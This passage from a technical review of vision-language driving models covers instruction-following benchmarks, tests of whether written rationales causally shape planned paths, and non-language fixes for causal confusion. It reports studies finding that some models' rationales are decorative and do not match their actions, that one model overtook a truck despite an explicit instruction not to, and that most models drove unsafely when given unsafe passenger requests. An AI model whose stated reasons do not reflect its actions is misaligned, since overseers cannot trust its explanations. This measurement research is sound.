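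You et al. also measured how much the opposite instructions changed the car's movements. For each pair, they averaged the distance between the car's positions in the two runs over 101 moments after the instruction. For Alpamayo 1.5, the median distance over all pairs was 0.15 metres, and the median speed difference in the speed-related pairs was only 0.21 km/h. For SimLingo, the medians were 2.61 metres and 3.51 km/h.

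Some of these speed tasks are odd. One pair sets targets of 20.25–21.75 km/h in one run and 22.25–23.75 km/h in the other, over about a metre and a half of road, and a passenger would hardly care if the car missed them. But the midpoints of even these ranges are 2 km/h apart, almost ten times the typical change in Alpamayo 1.5's speed, so narrow targets can't explain why its two runs were so similar.

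### Does the wording matter?

None of the models tested in CARLA completed both instructions of any pair under all three wordings. Among the instructions that each model carried out under at least one wording, You and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 failed 12 of 16 under another wording, SimLingo 9 of 15 and LMDrive 3 of 17. Shao and colleagues trained LMDrive on eight phrasings of each instruction, which may have made it less sensitive to wording.

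A model that fails on a reworded instruction may still have understood it. SimLingo succeeded with "Turn left at this intersection" but failed with "Take the left turn at the junction" and "At this intersection, go left". In both failures, its movements still met a looser standard for the left turn, but the run failed on safety. Since You and colleagues ran each wording only once, the difference could also be chance variation between runs. They contrast their test with ICR-Drive, another 2026 benchmark, which alters an instruction and measures the effect on the driving score.

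### Six requests that a car should not carry out

A car that follows every instruction would also be dangerous, so You and colleagues added six cases in which obeying would be unsafe, illegal or impossible. In two of them, the instruction is to park in an occupied space. In the other four, it is to overtake at once when this is unsafe, follow another car less than one second behind, drive at 14 metres per second or more despite the speed limit, or cut in dangerously. The right response is a safe fallback in two cases, a refusal in two, and a safer version of what the passenger wanted in two.

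| Model | Drove safely (of 6) | Did the forbidden thing (of 6) | Gave the right response (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0-4B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Impromptu-VLA | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SimLingo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OneVL | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only three correct responses were refusals. No model produced either a fallback or a safer alternative in the 24 runs that called for one. SimLingo and OneVL never did what the passenger wrongly asked, but they drove unsafely in all six cases, so obeying the passenger did not cause their unsafe driving.

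LMDrive's result looks the best, and its training included misleading instructions that it had to reject. But a car that ignores all instructions would also appear to reject these. You et al. did not include matching harmless requests, such as overtaking when the road is clear, which would show whether LMDrive refuses selectively. They describe the six cases as exploratory.

### Why do the models fail?

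A model can fail an instruction because it cannot perform the manoeuvre, was never trained on such instructions, or ignores language. You et al. say that their scores alone do not identify the cause.

Weak driving skill explains much of the CARLA result. Several models learned from real recordings and had never driven in CARLA, and You and colleagues tested them through adapters they built to connect the models to the simulator. On 24 separate routes without passenger instructions, they scored each car from 0 to 1 on how far and how promptly it got. SimLingo scored 0.77, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 0.30, and OneVL, Impromptu-VLA and Qwen-Drive all scored below 0.05. A car that barely moves can't follow instructions, however well its model interprets them. When Alpamayo 1.5 had to visit one parking space and return to another, it hit a fixed object in one of two runs and stood still about 95% of the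 time in both.

When success is this rare, most successes on one instruction will not be matched by a success on the opposite one, whatever the cause. LMDrive succeeded in about 12% of its runs, so if its results on opposite instructions were independent, about 88% of its successes would be unmatched. The same calculation for all six models, using each model's own success rate, gives about 91%, close to the observed 93.2%. Models that tried to follow every instruction and usually failed would therefore produce a similar figure. The calculation is rough because some scenes are easier than others, and an easy scene makes both successes more likely.

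Scores are higher under a looser standard that gives credit for roughly the right movement. SimLingo succeeded in 48.70% of its CARLA runs and completed 35.94% of its pairs, while Alpamayo 1.5 completed 30.73% of its pairs. But the looser rules don't always require the car to avoid the opposite behaviour, so a single path can count as a success for both instructions in a pair. The true rate at which these models attempt what the passenger asks probably lies between the strict and loose figures.

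Open-loop tests give better evidence that some models ignore instructions, because poor control of the car doesn't affect the results. You et al. used 241 pairs from a Waymo dataset, each contrasting an instruction to stop with one to keep going, or an instruction to drive slowly with one to drive at normal speed. The last column shows in how many pairs each model would follow both instructions if its successes on the two were independent.

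| Model | Single instructions (%) | Pairs (%) | Pairs if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveMA-2B | 38.38 | 1.24 | 14.7 |
| Qwen-Drive-RL | 35.06 | 0 | 12.3 |
| Fast-dDrive | 34.85 | 0 | 12.1 |
| Qwen-Drive-SFT | 34.44 | 0 | 11.9 |

These models succeeded on individual instructions often enough to complete many pairs by chance, but they almost never completed a pair. This would be expected of a model that plans the same path whatever the instruction. In a larger set of 441 pairs, the reference paths for the two instructions were 3.96 metres apart on average, but the models' paths differed by only 0.18 to 0.36 metres. Low skill can't easily explain this, because a model that understood the instructions but planned badly would probably still plan different paths for the two instructions.

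Alpamayo 1.5's nearly identical runs in the reconstructed scenes, where it clearly could drive, support the same conclusion. In CARLA, it also clearly chose wrongly at least once. When told "Do not overtake; remain behind the slow truck", it overtook the truck and described the overtaking in its written rationale. Whether such a rationale affects the path or only accompanies it is a separate question.

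A model may ignore an instruction because its training never required it to use that kind of instruction. LMDrive's data contain 56 basic instructions, mostly about turns, lanes and hazards, and none resembles a request to remember a parking space and return to it later. If this is the cause, better data should help, as Action Dreaming did for SimLingo's predicted paths. However, SimLingo's low strict scores in CARLA show that predicting a suitable path does not ensure that the model completes the task. You et al. recommend training on several feasible actions for each scene, but they did not train a model this way.

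Further experiments could separate the causes. If removing the instruction, or swapping it with one from another scene, leaves the path unchanged, the model is not using the instruction. If the path changes but the task still fails, giving the car's controller a correct plan would show whether the controller can carry it out. In closed loop, You and colleagues tested empty, neutral and swapped instructions on only two versions of SimLingo in three reconstructed scenes, which is too few to settle the question for the other models. Their main comparisons also used a single random seed, so small differences between models, such as SimLingo's 7.81 and Alpamayo 1.5's 8.07 in CARLA, mean little.

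## Does reasoning in words tie the decision to the right objects?

When Alpamayo 1.5 overtook the truck it had been told to stay behind, its written rationale described the overtaking. This match doesn't show that the words influenced the path. Much of the interest in models that reason in words comes from the hope that they do. A model that first writes "a pedestrian is crossing, so I stop" has to find the pedestrian in the image. If its path then depends on that sentence, the car stops because of the pedestrian and not, for example, because of how the intersection looks.

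The evidence so far mostly suggests that reasoning in words does not tie the decision to the right objects. Five models trained on accident videos changed their decisions about as often when an irrelevant object disappeared as when the object that caused the accident did. In two driving models that plan paths, changing the content of the rationale had less effect than deleting it. Alpamayo 1.5 responded more to the content, although a smaller test of the same model found no response.

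### Three tests, and three cars that brake

Suppose three cars approach an intersection where a pedestrian is crossing. Each generates the sentence "a pedestrian is crossing, so I stop" and brakes. Car A brakes because of its sentence. Car B brakes because of the pedestrian in the image, and its sentence has no effect. Car C brakes at every intersection, and its sentence mentions the pedestrian only because one is visible.

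| Car | What makes it brake | Pedestrian removed from the image | Sentence replaced with "the road is clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Its sentence about the pedestrian | Drives on | Drives on |
| B | The pedestrian in the image | Drives on | Brakes |
| C | The intersection | Brakes | Brakes |

The rationale matches the action in all three cars, so we can't tell them apart by reading it. The rationale causes the action only in car A, where a different rationale would have led to a different action. Removing the pedestrian from the image distinguishes car C from the other two. Removing an irrelevant object as well, such as a parked car, checks whether the model reacts to any change in the image. Replacing the rationale distinguishes car A from car B.

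Car B also responds to the right object, although its words don't affect its driving. It may be the safest of the three, since a mistaken sentence can't make it drive at a pedestrian. A model can therefore fail the replacement test and still respond to the right objects, but its rationale is then no evidence of what it responds to.

The remaining test compares attention in a model that reasons in words with attention in a similar model that doesn't. If reasoning in words ties the decision to the right objects, it should shift attention towards the pedestrian. As with the earlier heat maps, though, that shift would not by itself prove that the decision relies on the pedestrian.

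### More stopping, but not clearly better decisions

Oh and Lee tested counterfactual reasoning, in which a model infers what would have happened without the cause of an accident. They combined three dashcam collections into a set of 8,005 videos. A large vision-language model labelled each video with a description, a what-if question, its answer and the right decision (stop, slow down or keep going).

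They then trained two versions of each of five smaller models. One version wrote whether there was an accident, what happened and why, and then gave a decision. The other also wrote the what-if question and answer before deciding. Because both versions wrote out the cause before deciding, comparing them isolates the effect of the what-if step.

The table shows the percentage of each kind of video that the models got right, without and with that step. The last column averages these percentages, weighted by each kind's share of the test set. The right decision was to keep going in half the videos, and each of the other two decisions was right in a quarter.

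| Model | Stop | Slow down | Keep going | All videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 20.4 → 26.2 | 29.2 → 24.9 | 78.0 → 67.2 | 51.4 → 46.4 |
| InternVL2-2B | 17.3 → 26.5 | 22.8 → 26.2 | 83.2 → 78.8 | 51.6 → 52.6 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 20.1 → 27.8 | 25.4 → 27.4 | 74.3 → 73.8 | 48.5 → 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 21.7 → 45.7 | 38.2 → 36.7 | 59.3 → 45.1 | 44.6 → 43.2 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 16.9 → 30.0 | 26.7 → 30.0 | 69.7 → 53.8 | 45.8 → 41.9 |

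After what-if reasoning, every model stopped correctly more often but was worse at recognising when to keep going. Total accuracy rose slightly in two models and fell in three. Always answering "keep going" would score 50%, better than six of the ten versions. Weighting the three decisions equally gives slightly better results, with three models gaining about three points each. Still, most of the extra correct stops reflect a greater tendency to brake.

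On videos of normal driving, Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose to stop or slow down in 25% of them without what-if reasoning and in 69% with it. When Oh and Lee inserted text about a hazard into the videos, the rate with what-if reasoning rose to 72%, but harmless text raised it to 79%, so the model was not simply responding to the mention of danger. The shift towards stopping persisted after further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs.

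Annotators checked 100 of the labels and found that 14 contained major errors or described things that weren't in the video. Oh and Lee say that the trends were identical on the other 86, but InternVL2-1B made fewer correct stops on those with what-if reasoning. The percentages imply that only nine of the 86 videos called for a stop, so this check is weak evidence either way.

### Did the cause of the accident matter to the decision?

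To find which parts of the image influenced the models' words, Oh and Lee took words such as "car" or "pedestrian" in the output and measured how much the probability of each word changed when they removed one patch of the image. They then compared the most influential patches with a box drawn around the object that caused the accident. The score is the area shared by the patches and the box, divided by the total area they cover. If the box covers 10 patches and the most influential patches are those 10 and 40 others, the score is 10/50, or 20%.

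When Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave its decision, the score was 19.8% without what-if reasoning and 19.9% with it. For InternVL2.5-1B, it rose from 8.6% to 9.7%. The score rose in all five comparisons, including those with reinforcement learning, but never by more than 1.1 percentage points. Oh and Lee reasonably say this difference is not meaningful. The measure shows what supported the word "pedestrian", which may differ from what supported the decision to stop.

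To test the decision directly, Oh and Lee took frames from before the collision and masked the object that would cause it, an irrelevant object, or a piece of background. The table shows how often each model's decision changed.

| Model | Without what-if: cause | Other object | Background | With what-if: cause | Other object | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 45.5% | 46.3% | 47.5% | 49.4% | 49.8% | 50.8% |
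| InternVL2-2B | 40.8% | 36.7% | 38.5% | 45.1% | 40.4% | 41.6% |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.2% | 38.2% | 37.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.8% | 52.4% | 54.6% | 51.9% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 43.4% | 39.6% | 41.4% | 50.8% | 51.9% | 51.3% |

A model that stopped for the right reason would change its decision often in the "cause" columns and rarely in the others. InternVL2-2B comes closest, but the gap between its "cause" columns and the others is under five points and was nearly as large without what-if reasoning. VideoLLaMA2-7B had a similar gap without what-if reasoning and lost it with what-if reasoning. Oh and Lee report that people who judged the same kinds of edit changed their decisions mainly when the cause disappeared.

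Removing a piece of background changed the decision in 36% to 52% of cases. The models may react to any edit, or their answers may vary a lot even on the same video. Running each unedited video twice would distinguish these explanations. Either way, the decision is poorly tied to the cause of the accident.

These results apply to fairly small models that choose among three words after training on a few thousand videos. A large driving model that plans a path might do better, and testing one requires a different kind of edit.

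### Replacing the rationale

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) had four driving models write a rationale for each scene, then edited the text, fed it back and recorded how far the planned path moved. They kept the images and the car's motion the same.

Some of their edits changed the decision in the text, by rewriting it ("nudge left" became "nudge right"), negating it or swapping in a decision from another scene. Others deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length. Since a model may react to any change of wording, they also tested a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

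$$\Delta_T(s)=d_T(s)-d_{\text{paraphrase}}(s)$$

Here $d_T(s)$ is the average distance between the original path and the path after edit $T$ in scene $s$. If a rewritten decision moves the path by 0.9 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, the change in meaning accounts for 0.6 m. The table gives the average of $\Delta_T$ in metres. The last column shows how far the path moved when the cameras went blank.

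| Model and data | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Rewritten | Negated | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

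AutoVLA and ORION reacted most when their text was deleted or replaced with filler. They depend more on having some text in that position than on what it says. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, deleting the rationale changed almost nothing, but all three changes of meaning moved the path by about half a metre or more.

Manalu and colleagues describe even this as weak coupling, because the largest effect was only 19.5% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison may be too harsh, because a car without cameras can plan a path anywhere, whereas changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" should move the path by perhaps a metre or two. For Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the decision moved the end of the path by 2.1 m more than a paraphrase did, which is a considerable change on a road. However, these distances don't show whether the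 path moved in the direction described in the new sentence.

### Agreement without influence, and influence without agreement

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited rationales agreed with the planned paths. For scenes in which a model's rationale called for a move to the left or right, they checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93%). The rate was 71 of 155 (46%) for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 (49%) for Alpamayo-R1, about the rate expected from guessing left or right at random.

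How well a model's rationales matched its path therefore did not show how much they influenced it. AutoVLA's rationales nearly always matched its path, but changing their meaning had little effect on it, much as in car B or car C. Alpamayo 1.5's rationales influenced its path more, but the side they named was almost no help in predicting where the path ended.

The result for the Alpamayo models may look worse than it is. Many of their rationales describe a small "nudge" around an obstacle, but the test checks only where the path ends, several seconds later. If the road bends left, a car that correctly nudges half a metre to the right will still end up on the left. Measuring the path from the centre of the lane would fix this. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 m apart, which suggests that its rationales mostly described turns, and the end of the path is a fair test for turns.

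### Two different answers for Alpamayo 1.5

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Alpamayo 1.5 and OpenREAD, another driving VLA model, and reached a different conclusion about Alpamayo. In their scene, a car accelerates straight through an intersection on a green light. They replaced each model's rationale with five others, which called for caution because of a pedestrian, emergency braking for a red light, fast acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. If the rationale controlled the path, the five paths would spread out. They repeated the test after hiding the camera images, the car's past motion, or both.

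| What the model could use besides the rationale | OpenREAD | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Images and past motion | No effect | No effect |
| Images only | No effect | No effect |
| Past motion only | Some effect | No effect |
| Neither | Clear effect | No effect |

OpenREAD used the rationale only when it had no images. That could be sensible, because a car that sees a green light shouldn't brake because of a rationale that describes a red one. This doesn't justify the behaviour of Alpamayo 1.5, whose path didn't depend on the rationale even when the model had no other information. Chembu and colleagues conclude that its reasoning is decorative.

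Chembu and colleagues' finding of no visible effect conflicts with the half-metre effects that Manalu and colleagues measured in the same model. The most likely explanation is the difference in scale. Chembu and colleagues judged the spread of the paths by eye in a single scene, while Manalu and colleagues averaged over 349 driving events, with three random seeds and a control for wording. An average of 0.6 m is compatible with no effect in some scenes and a large one in others. The two groups may also have inserted the text in different ways that affected the results. The larger study is better evidence of how Alpamayo 1.5 usually behaves, but the single scene shows that the rationale sometimes has no visible effect.

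### Does the rationale follow the image?

Even if a rationale influences the path, it helps only if it describes what is in the scene. Manalu and colleagues tested this by erasing the object that each rationale named, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadow and reflections. They erased 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA, then had the models write new rationales from the edited images.

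The new rationales no longer mentioned the erased object, so the words did depend on the image. The planned path didn't always change to match. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but it planned nearly the same path. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened. They also didn't erase irrelevant objects for comparison, so their test can't show the selectivity that was missing in the accident videos. The two studies don't conflict, because one is about what the model writes and the other is about what it decides.

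Mentioning an object is also easier than determining whether it matters. Chembu and colleagues built their main benchmark around this difference, writing 7,285 questions about scenes from nuScenes and putting them to ten driving models and three general-purpose ones. For example, suppose a car reaches an intersection with a green light, a pedestrian beside the crosswalk and a parked car. The light is the reason the car proceeds. The pedestrian would become a reason to stop by stepping into the road, and the parked car is irrelevant.

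The general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2 scored highest, at 70.6%, where guessing would give 45.8%. Alpamayo 1.5, which was trained from a Cosmos-Reason model, scored 36.9%. Scores fell below the guessing rate partly because answers that the scoring program couldn't read counted as wrong. On average, the driving models scored 6.8 points lower on questions about irrelevant objects than on questions about relevant ones, while the general-purpose models scored 6.5 points higher. Training on driving may therefore have made models more likely to treat a conspicuous object as a cause.

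Across the 13 models, the score on these questions had a correlation of only about −0.1 with the accuracy of the planned path, so models that were better at explaining which objects matter were generally no better at planning.

### Gains from reasoning, and rewards for agreement

*Alpamayo-R1* and several other papers report that a model drives better when it first reasons in words. The driving can improve even if the written rationale isn't the reason for the action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. For instance, learning to write about pedestrians might improve the model's internal features, and therefore its path, even if the model doesn't use the written sentence to choose that path.

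A planner's score can also improve because its general driving habits change. Oh and Lee compared path planners trained with and without counterfactual reasoning. In scenes where the human driver moved at least half a metre sideways, the planner trained with counterfactual reasoning moved that far only 5.6% of the time, compared with 18.9% for the planner trained without it. On the mostly straight roads of nuScenes, rarely moving sideways can keep the average error low.

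The developers of Alpamayo tried to connect the model's written reasoning to its driving. According to Chembu and colleagues, the reinforcement learning rewarded good reasoning, an accurate and safe path, and agreement between the two. Rewarding good reasoning alone had made the paths less accurate, and the reward for agreement was meant to prevent this.

Some evidence suggests that this training strengthened the influence of the rationale. Manalu and colleagues tested Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5, which according to them share a design, though only the second had reinforcement learning. Negating the decision had an effect of 0.10 m in the first and 0.60 m in the second. No one has isolated the reward for agreement as the cause, and paths did not end on the announced side more often. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the same reward caused Alpamayo's low score on their questions by tying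 its reasoning to familiar driving. They base this on three models with different rewards and did not retrain any of them.

More accurate paths don't guarantee better rationales either. Foutter and colleagues had an annotator compare an Alpamayo model's rationales for 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The path often improved even when the rationale stayed the same or got worse.

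They then trained a planner of their own with a reward for consistency. Its rationale has three parts: a description of the scene, a justification and a decision. A second model, called Pinocchio, checks five links, from the image to the description, from the description to the justification, from the justification to the decision, and from both the decision and the justification to the path. With $R(u,v)=1$ if $v$ is consistent with $u$ and 0 otherwise, a rationale passes only if

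$$\mathcal F=\prod_{(u,v)\in\mathcal C}R(u,v)=1,$$

where $\mathcal C$ is the set of five links. One broken link is enough to fail. The table shows the results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States.

| Training | Path error (lower is better) | Justification fits path | All five links hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Reward for an accurate path | 4.17 | 59.1% | 43.4% |
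| Reward for reasoning like the expert | 4.28 | 64.8% | 57.5% |
| Reward for consistency and an accurate path | 4.32 | 71.1% | 61.4% |

Compared with rewarding only an accurate path, the reward for consistency raised the share of fully consistent rationales by 18 percentage points and increased path error by about 4%. Some of the gain in consistency may be specific to how Google's Gemini model judges rationales, because Gemini both supplied the labels that trained Pinocchio and scored the finished planners. Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators on most links, but less reliably on whether the justification followed from the description.

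A consistent rationale can still be a by-product that has no effect on the path. Foutter and colleagues prove that a model whose rationale determines its path must pass all five checks, but they point out that the reverse doesn't hold. Car B, for example, would pass every time. To show that the rationale causes the path, someone has to change the rationale, for example from "keep the lane" to "turn right", and see the path turn right. Foutter and colleagues also trained a version with a reward based on swapping rationales, which is closer to such a test. Only 43.9% of its rationales passed all five checks, about the same as with the reward for an accurate path, but this reward wasn't meant to make rationales pass those checks.

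If consistency makes a planner respond to the right objects, the benefit should appear in unfamiliar situations. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming vehicles to 66 German scenes. The planner trained for consistency changed its path appropriately in 31.8% of them, compared with 24.2% for the planner rewarded only for accurate paths and 15.4% for Alpamayo 1.5. A stricter score also required the planner to identify the hazard in its rationale and give it as the reason for the response. The planner trained for consistency scored 7.6% (about five scenes) on this measure, and Alpamayo 1.5 scored 4.6% (about three). In roughly three quarters of the scenes where the planner trained for consistency reacted to the hazard, it did not give the correct reason in its rationale.

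## How well do methods without language correct the same fault?

Language is an indirect way to correct a driving network. To make the network brake for the pedestrian rather than the look of the intersection, an engineer can also mark the pedestrian in the training images, reduce the intersection's influence on the network's internal features, or change the network's inputs and the demonstrations it imitates. Language guidance is worth the effort only if it works better than these methods or corrects something they can't.

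To test a correction fairly, researchers should train the same network on the same drives with and without it, then have both versions drive where the usual correlations fail. Maps of relevant objects have the best evidence by this standard, because they nearly doubled a network's success rate in an unfamiliar simulated town. Changing the training targets also greatly improved closed-loop driving, but that improvement was measured on standard routes. A planner designed to remove misleading context also improved, but it still depended heavily on the car's own speed.

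### Marking the relevant objects

Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, trained a network called CIL++ to copy an expert program in CARLA. The network receives three camera images, the car's speed and a navigation command. For each training image, the simulator supplied a map that marks vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders up to 20 or 40 metres away, depending on the town. Training shrinks this map to the network's grid of image regions, scales it to sum to one, and adds a penalty for attention that differs from it:

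$$\mathcal L_{\text{att}}=\sum_j M_j\ln\frac{M_j}{A_j}$$

Here $M_j$ is region $j$'s share of the map and $A_j$ is its attention weight. The published formula also includes a small constant to avoid division by zero. After training, the network drives without maps.

This is the same divergence that Kim and colleagues used in 2019 to preserve the effect of advice, but an object map replaces the attention produced by a sentence. This changes the penalty for attending to irrelevant objects. If the network gives 0.3 of its attention to a pedestrian, 0.3 to a traffic light and 0.4 to a billboard, with or without advice, the 2019 penalty is zero. With a map that gives the pedestrian and the light 0.5 each, the new penalty is 0.51 nats, and it reaches zero only when the billboard's share has moved to the other two. The new penalty therefore discourages both reliance on irrelevant objects and neglect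 of relevant ones.

However, the maps are a crude measure of importance. A lorry that covers 30 regions gets 15 times as much attention as a pedestrian who covers two, and a parked car counts as much as one pulling out. The maps also do nothing about the speed reading.

The next table gives the share of trips the car completed in another town and in new weather, after training on 14 hours of data from one town. Each figure is the average of three runs, with the standard deviation.

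| Use of the maps | Success (%) | Needs maps while driving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 ± 8.1 | No |
| Extra image channel | 42.0 ± 7.2 | Yes |
| Filter on the image | 66.0 ± 9.2 | Yes |
| Attention penalty | 79.3 ± 13.0 | No |
| Attention penalty, imperfect maps | 71.3 ± 6.1 | No |

The penalty helped most when there was little training data. With four hours of data, it raised the success rate from 16% to 65%. Porres and colleagues also trained a network on 55 hours of data from six towns and tested it in one of those towns in new weather. The success rate barely changed, at 73.3% against 70.0%, but the driving score rose from 36.5 to 58.2 because the car committed fewer infractions.

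The random patches of noise added to the maps were meant to imitate the errors of a real perception system. A real system might instead miss the same kind of object every time. If it never marked cyclists, the penalty would train the network to ignore them.

The heat maps became much easier to read. In one scene, however, the networks trained with and without the penalty both braked for a pedestrian, although only one had a clear attention map. A masking test would be needed to show that the extra successes came from responding to the marked objects.

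### Adjusting for the driving context

Marking objects requires someone to decide which ones matter. CausalVAD, the planner by Tang and colleagues, instead tries to remove the influence of the surroundings, which can be a confounder, a common cause of what the network sees and what the driver does. For example, an intersection slows both the other cars and the driver, so the recordings exaggerate how much the driver reacts to the other cars.

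Backdoor adjustment corrects for this. With $X$ for what the network sees, $Y$ for the driver's action and $z$ for the context, the formula is

$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_z P(Y\mid X,z)\,P(z).$$

In words, it measures how the action depends on the scene within each context, then averages over the contexts according to how common each one is overall. Suppose a recording contains 1,000 moments:

| Place | Moments | Moments when other cars brake | Driver slows if they brake | Driver slows if they don't |
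|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 200 | 160 | 90% | 60% |
| Elsewhere | 800 | 80 | 50% | 5% |

In the raw data, the driver slows in 184 of the 240 moments when other cars brake (77%) and in 60 of the other 760 (8%), a gap of 69 percentage points. The adjusted figures are $0.2\times90+0.8\times50=58\%$ and $0.2\times60+0.8\times5=16\%$, a gap of 42 points, so the intersections account for the other 27.

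The adjustment is correct only if the contexts capture every common cause, and driving recordings don't come with a list of contexts. Tang and colleagues therefore ran a trained VAD planner over the nuScenes training data and collected the vectors with which it represents objects, parts of the road and the movements of other road users. They grouped similar vectors and stored the centre of each group, which gave 10 typical vectors for objects, 3 for the road and 6 for movements. They then trained a new planner from scratch with these fixed. For a vector $S$, the planner estimates the part $C$ that the stored vectors can predict and subtracts it:

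$$S_{\text{clean}}=S-G\odot C$$

The gate $G$ consists of learned numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much to remove. Tang and colleagues give the example of a bus cutting in from the next lane. Vehicles in straight lanes nearly always continue straight in nuScenes, so the planner's vector for the bus is biased toward it going straight too. Subtracting the part of the vector that can be predicted from the lane makes the bus's sideways movement easier to detect.

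This subtraction gives the same result as the averaging in the formula only under certain assumptions, including that each vector is the sum of a causal part and a contextual part. Tang and colleagues call their method an approximation. The stored vectors also may not represent contexts. Tang and colleagues chose the numbers of these vectors to match the 10 object categories, 3 road classes and 6 predicted paths used with nuScenes, so a group could correspond to a kind of object rather than a context.

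### Did CausalVAD stop relying on the wrong cues?

On nuScenes recordings, the method had an average path error of 0.54 m and a collision rate of 0.11%, compared with 0.74 m and 0.44% for VAD-tiny, the planner it modifies. These results are open-loop, and KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) illustrates that in open-loop tests, a car that swerves off the road can have a smaller path error than one that only changes speed within its lane.

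Tang and colleagues also compared common and rare manoeuvres. VAD-tiny's error was 0.75 m when driving straight and 1.07 m when turning, while CausalVAD's was 0.55 m and 0.69 m. The smaller rise suggests that CausalVAD is less biased towards going straight, although VAD-tiny's collision rate was lower in turns (0.29%) than on straight roads (0.48%). The turns came from the same collection as the training data, so they were rare but not out of distribution.

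A more direct test gave both planners a false speed reading.

| Speed reading | VAD-tiny error (m) | CausalVAD error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Zero | 6.94 | 4.80 |
| Half the true speed | 3.80 | 2.84 |
| 1.5 times the true speed | 4.08 | 3.26 |
| 100 metres per second | 18.31 | 6.01 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that their training reduced the dependence on speed, but with a speed reading of zero, the error grew about ninefold in both planners. Measured in metres, CausalVAD's increase was 31% smaller than the other planner's, and for the two moderate distortions it was 19% to 25% smaller. The planners differed clearly only at the absurd reading of 100 metres per second. The limited improvement is unsurprising, because the method adjusts the vectors for objects, roads and other road users but not the car's own speed. The set-up is also unclear, because the paper's supplement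 describes VAD-tiny as having no input about the car's own state.

Another test added noise to the vectors that represent the road. At the highest noise level, VAD-tiny's error rose to 2.35 m and CausalVAD's to 0.86 m. Tang and colleagues treat this as proof that their method cut a spurious link. But the road is also a legitimate cue for steering, and a planner that ignored it would be just as insensitive to the noise.

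The best evidence comes from Bench2Drive, where CausalVAD and VAD-tiny drove in closed loop after training only on nuScenes. CausalVAD had a driving score of 49.8 but completed only 19.4% of the routes, compared with 42.7 and 14.2% for VAD-tiny. The method therefore helped under a large distribution shift. When the speed reading was zero, the driving score fell to 18.1 for CausalVAD and 12.1 for VAD-tiny.

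### Changing what the network copies

Imitation can also go wrong because the recorded path is a poor target. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* attributes causal confusion mainly to noise in these paths, such as small deviations caused by driving style or control errors. The network's input doesn't show the reason for such a deviation, so the network may learn to associate it with something irrelevant. The paper's method takes most of its targets from the network's own perception of lanes and other road users.

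The network finds the centrelines of the car's current lane and the lanes beside it, and learns to choose the lane where the expert's path ended. Training moves each point of the recorded path to the nearest point on that lane's centreline, if one is close enough. It also penalises a planned path that would overlap another road user's predicted position. The penalty for each overlap is $\max(0,\beta-d_t)$, where $d_t$ is the distance between the car's planned position and the other road user's predicted position at moment $t$. With $\beta=4$ m, the penalty for planning to pass 1.5 m from a van's predicted position would be 2.5.

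The next table gives the same network's success rate in two kinds of Bench2Drive scenario as these targets are added one at a time.

| Training targets | Path error (m) | Merging (%) | Overtaking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded path only | 0.87 | 16.5 | 13.3 |
| With lane centrelines | 0.78 | 24.4 | 26.3 |
| With choice of lane | 0.75 | 23.8 | 44.4 |
| With overlap penalty | 0.77 | 35.0 | 73.3 |
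| New targets without imitation loss | 2.89 | 31.3 | 35.6 |

The overlap penalty raised the average success rate from 34% to 54% while slightly increasing the path error, so an open-loop test would not have shown its benefit. Without the imitation loss, the car planned paths almost three metres from the recorded ones but succeeded more than twice as often as with imitation alone.

On the full benchmark, the method had a driving score of 78.1, compared with 42.4 for VAD, but a comfort score of only 12.4, compared with 46.0. These are standard routes in the simulator that supplied the training data, so they don't test how the method drives when a correlation from training breaks. Better targets could also improve driving without changing which cues the network uses. Moving the path back to the centreline can also remove responses that the network should learn, such as moving half a metre to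 the left to give a cyclist room.

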